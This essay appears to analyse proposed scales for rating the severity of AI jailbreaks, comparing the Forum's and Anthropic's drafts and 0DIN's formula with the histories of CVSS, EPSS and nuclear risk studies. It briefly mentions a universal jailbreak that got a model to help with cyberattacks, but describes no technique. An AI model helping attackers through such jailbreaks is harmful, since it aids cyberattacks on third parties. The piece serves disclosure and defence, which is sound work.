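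The Forum kept the main ideas of Anthropic's draft, including the moving baseline, but changed some details. Capability gain now has a maximum score of 3 instead of 4. It also limits the rating in both directions, while in Anthropic's draft it overrides the other scores only when it is zero. For discovery, Tom's Hardware describes the lowest score in terms of cost and access and doesn't mention a trusted reporter keeping the technique secret. Leaving out secrecy may be an improvement, because a developer cannot know that nobody else has found the same technique.

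At the bottom of the capability gain scale, raters compare a jailbreak with existing tools, but for the new top score they compare it with the same model without safeguards. If a model is only slightly better than free tools, a complete jailbreak gives attackers the model's full ability but only a small advantage over those tools, so one rater could reasonably give it a 1 and another a 3. The Forum could settle this by requiring a large advantage over existing tools for any score of 3.

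Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the second. The four companies that worked on the earlier scale all belong to the Forum, so the similarity is weak evidence that independent groups reached the same answer.

### The first criticisms

The newsletter Resilient Cyber welcomed Anthropic's draft but doubted that AI companies should own a scale for rating their own failures. It wanted a body with wider membership to take over, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake too, but the companies do have the conflict of interest he describes.

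He also objected that Anthropic's four axes leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems. Microsoft similarly holds, according to Kumari's summary in *Explained*, that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. The two kinds of rating can coexist, because a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first needs a rating that applies to all its customers, while each customer needs to add what its own copy of the model can reach. As Resilient Cyber points out, experience with software flaws suggests that most customers won't add this.

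His other worry was that every company and regulator would invent its own scale. There are already several. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* has a published formula with different ingredients:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the last is the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. None of the four terms measures whether the attacker gained anything that existing tools don't already provide. The jailbreak in the last column of the invented case could therefore score high with 0DIN and get the lowest rating from the Forum. Both results could be correct, because 0DIN measures how widely safeguards fail and the Forum measures how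 much the failure helps an attacker.

### What happened to the standard score for software flaws

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005. A rater answers fixed questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack requires an account, and how badly it affects the system's data and availability. The rater then uses a published method to turn the answers into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and has revised it several times.

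| Problem | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using version 1 (2005) reported serious faults in the scoring | Version 2, June 2007 | About two years |
| Version 2 handled a flaw in one component that harms another badly, such as an escape from a virtual machine | Version 3.0, June 2015, added a "scope" question | Eight years |
| People used the score as a measure of risk | Version 3.1, June 2019, stated that it measures severity | Four years after version 3.0 |
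| Raters found the scope question confusing, and critics said the formula lacked justification | Version 4.0, November 2023, dropped the question and replaced the formula | Eight years after version 3.0 |

*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, criticized the CVSS formula for doing arithmetic on ranks. Raters may agree that "high" is worse than "low" without knowing how much worse, so someone has to justify the number assigned to each. For version 4.0, FIRST asked experts to compare groups of flaws and based the scores on the experts' ordering. The new scores still depend on opinion, but people can judge which of two flaws is worse more easily than they can choose a weight for a formula.

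The same objection applies to a jailbreak rating that adds up scores from 0 to 3. Posting a jailbreak online adds three points to its total, and so does raising its capability gain from 0 to 3. Treating these changes as equally serious requires evidence, which the Forum could gather by showing experts pairs of invented jailbreaks and asking which they would fix first.

People can also answer a published formula's questions inconsistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 people in a follow-up survey to rescore the same flaws, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The Forum's components involve at least as much judgement.

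The most damaging criticism was that CVSS scores do not predict attacks. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared scores with records of real exploits in 2014 and found that patching a flaw only because it had a high score was about as effective as choosing flaws at random. FIRST could fairly answer that CVSS measures severity rather than likelihood, but organisations needed to decide what to patch first, and CVSS was the score they had. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies set patching deadlines largely by CVSS scores for years, until the government replaced that policy in 2026 with a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system.

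In 2019, other researchers introduced a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST now hosts. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features of each flaw and data on observed attacks. Resilient Cyber reports that the third version performed 82% better than earlier ones, and that companies using it can cover as many exploited flaws as they would with a CVSS strategy while patching about an eighth as many flaws in total.

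EPSS improves quickly because its predictions can be checked against actual attacks. If it gives each of 100 flaws a 10% chance of being exploited in the next month, and attackers exploit thirty instead of about ten, the designers can adjust the model. A CVSS score of 8 makes no prediction that a month of data could test. EPSS doesn't account for how much harm a successful attack would do to a particular organisation, so it works best alongside a severity score.

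EPSS is also a useful precedent for checking a method with secret inputs. Some of the attack data comes from security companies that do not publish it, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. But FIRST publishes the predictions, so anyone who has records of attacks can check the predictions against them.

### Nuclear risk studies

Nuclear engineers had a harder problem than software researchers because they were estimating accidents that had hardly ever happened. The first large attempt was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400), in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT studied two American plants. They used event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first failure, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its causes. They combined these with failure rates for parts and error rates for operators, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in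 20,000 per reactor per year.

Public comment led to the quick correction of a large error in the 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment of nuclear accident risks. A study group of the American Physical Society found that the draft had underestimated later cancer deaths, largely by leaving out much of the long-term exposure from contaminated land. The final report, published about a year later, gave higher figures.

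Other problems remained, including how the team treated failures with a shared cause. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same cause always disables both, they fail together once in 100. Rasmussen's team often lacked the data to choose between such extremes and took the geometric mean:

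√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, or once in 1,000 attempts

This is halfway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale, but it may not be the true rate. SaferAI's modellers faced a similar problem with the inputs to their cyber risk estimates.

After complaints in Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. In its September 1978 report, the group approved of event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. But it found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It criticised the rule for shared failures, the shortage of data and the difficulty of following the calculations. It also thought the study team had dealt poorly with earlier comments, and that the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents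 with meteor strikes, was a poor guide to the study.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, more than three years after publication. Two months later, a fairly minor fault at the Three Mile Island plant, made worse by operators' mistakes, led to a partial core melt. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk while regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe. Although its numbers were unreliable, the method had identified the right kind of accident, and the NRC would have lost this most useful part of the study if it had rejected the whole study because of its numbers.

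The successor, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The NRC released a draft in February 1987. Reviewers objected to its use of expert judgement, saying that too many of the experts came from the laboratories doing the study and that the draft recorded their reasoning poorly. The NRC repeated much of the exercise with a wider range of experts, trained them in estimating probabilities, and documented their reasons. It published a second draft in 1989 and the final report in December 1990, 15 years after WASH-1400. The appendices include replies to the comments on both drafts.

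### Applying this to jailbreak ratings

Critics made the most progress where they could retrace a result. Anyone could recompute a CVSS score and see what each answer contributed, while Lewis's group had trouble following how WASH-1400 reached its figures. Jailbreak ratings are harder to retrace because a rater usually has to keep the technique secret until the developer fixes it. The Forum could avoid this problem by giving independent raters 20 old jailbreaks that no longer work on any current model, then publishing all the scores with the reasons. If raters often differed by two or more points on the same component, the definitions would need work before anyone relied on the totals. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, and this exercise would be a good way to do so.

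Stating assumptions also allowed critics to correct them. The rule for the two pumps was arbitrary, but Lewis's group could criticize it because the study described it. The most important assumption in a jailbreak rating is the baseline. If a rater writes only "no gain over existing tools," nobody can check the claim, so each rating should include its date and a list of the tools and models used for comparison. The list would be of little help to attackers because the tools on it are already available.

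The moving baseline also makes the ratings less useful to governments. When a free model catches up, a jailbreak's rating falls to the lowest level, even though attackers as a group are now better equipped. That rating is correct for a developer deciding what to fix, because blocking the jailbreak would no longer stop anyone. But a government tracking the overall danger would also need a rating against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022. Jackson and colleagues objected to measuring uplift against earlier AI systems for much the same reason.

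Both drafts need outcome data most. Software researchers could compare scores with recorded attacks, and a developer could do the same by searching its banned accounts for jailbreaks it had already rated. The comparison has to allow for how long each jailbreak worked, because developers will probably fix the worst ones first. Suppose 20 jailbreaks with a high rating each stay open for half a month and turn up in 5 cases of misuse, while 20 with a low rating each stay open for six months and turn up in 12. The high-rated jailbreaks turned up in 5 cases over 10 jailbreak-months, a rate of 0.5 per month, and the low-rated ones in 12 cases over 120, a rate of 0.1. The ratings would therefore be predicting misuse well, even though the low-rated jailbreaks turned up in more cases overall.

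Developers could publish these totals without describing any technique. The numbers would still be incomplete, because developers miss some misuse and a serious attack may happen too rarely to appear in a year of data. For the rarest and worst outcomes, it is more realistic to follow the nuclear approach of collecting data on the smaller failures that lead up to them and giving a wide range for the rest.

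The last condition is that the method's owner has to reply to comments. The NRC printed its answers to comments on NUREG-1150, so readers could see which objections it had accepted and why it had rejected others. Nobody has to reply to comments on a voluntary industry draft. Anthropic asked for comments by email, so other readers see a criticism only if its sender or Anthropic publishes it. The Forum could publish the comments it receives by 21 December, with its replies, and withhold only passages that describe working jailbreaks. Readers could then also see whether anyone had proposed different scores or cut-offs, which the online critics of SaferAI's risk models did not do.

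Outsiders have a practical reason to want public comment on shared rating methods. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that external researchers need effective ways to report jailbreaks. It mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found no universal jailbreak for that model. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that many researchers either do not report flaws in AI systems or tell only one developer, even when other companies' models have the same flaw. They proposed a standard report form and a coordination centre to send reports to every company affected. Such a centre could also give each jailbreak a first rating, so that developers would no longer be the only ones rating jailbreaks of their own models.

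The US government, by contrast, does not plan to publish the details of a method for evaluating models' cyber risks that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic, Semafor's *View* reports. Critics compared this to approving medicines by a secret process. Semafor's columnist thought the method was too undeveloped to contain much worth hiding, and that the government might reasonably want to keep what it learned about offensive abilities private. But a government can publish its method without publishing its results, and methods are easiest to correct early in their development.

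Most of a rating method doesn't depend on the AI model being rated, which weakens the common objection that models change faster than a public consultation can finish. The fastest full revision of CVSS took two years, while OpenAI gave a model its first Critical cyber rating in the four months between Anthropic's draft and the Forum's. But the definitions of scope and discovery can stay the same for years, even if the list of baseline tools needs to change every month. The Forum could therefore consult on the definitions occasionally and update the list without a consultation. EPSS is updated in a similar way, by feeding new data into an existing model. The four months between the drafts also suggest that a small group of companies can revise a draft quickly. Commenters get about six weeks, which is enough time to criticise definitions but probably too short to test them on real jailbreaks.

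The other objection, that people may agree on a poor measure, is harder to answer because this happened with CVSS. It became the common standard years before anyone had carefully compared it with attacks, and by then companies had built contracts, software and deadlines around it. The payment card industry, for instance, made a score of 4.0 or above grounds for failing a security scan. A jailbreak rating could become fixed in the same way if a government tied export controls to it, and companies would then have a strong reason to argue about capability gain whenever a model was at risk of suspension. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on Version 1.0 during the comment period. It would be safer to extend that advice until independent raters have shown they can agree on scores and developers have compared at least a year of ratings with observed misuse.
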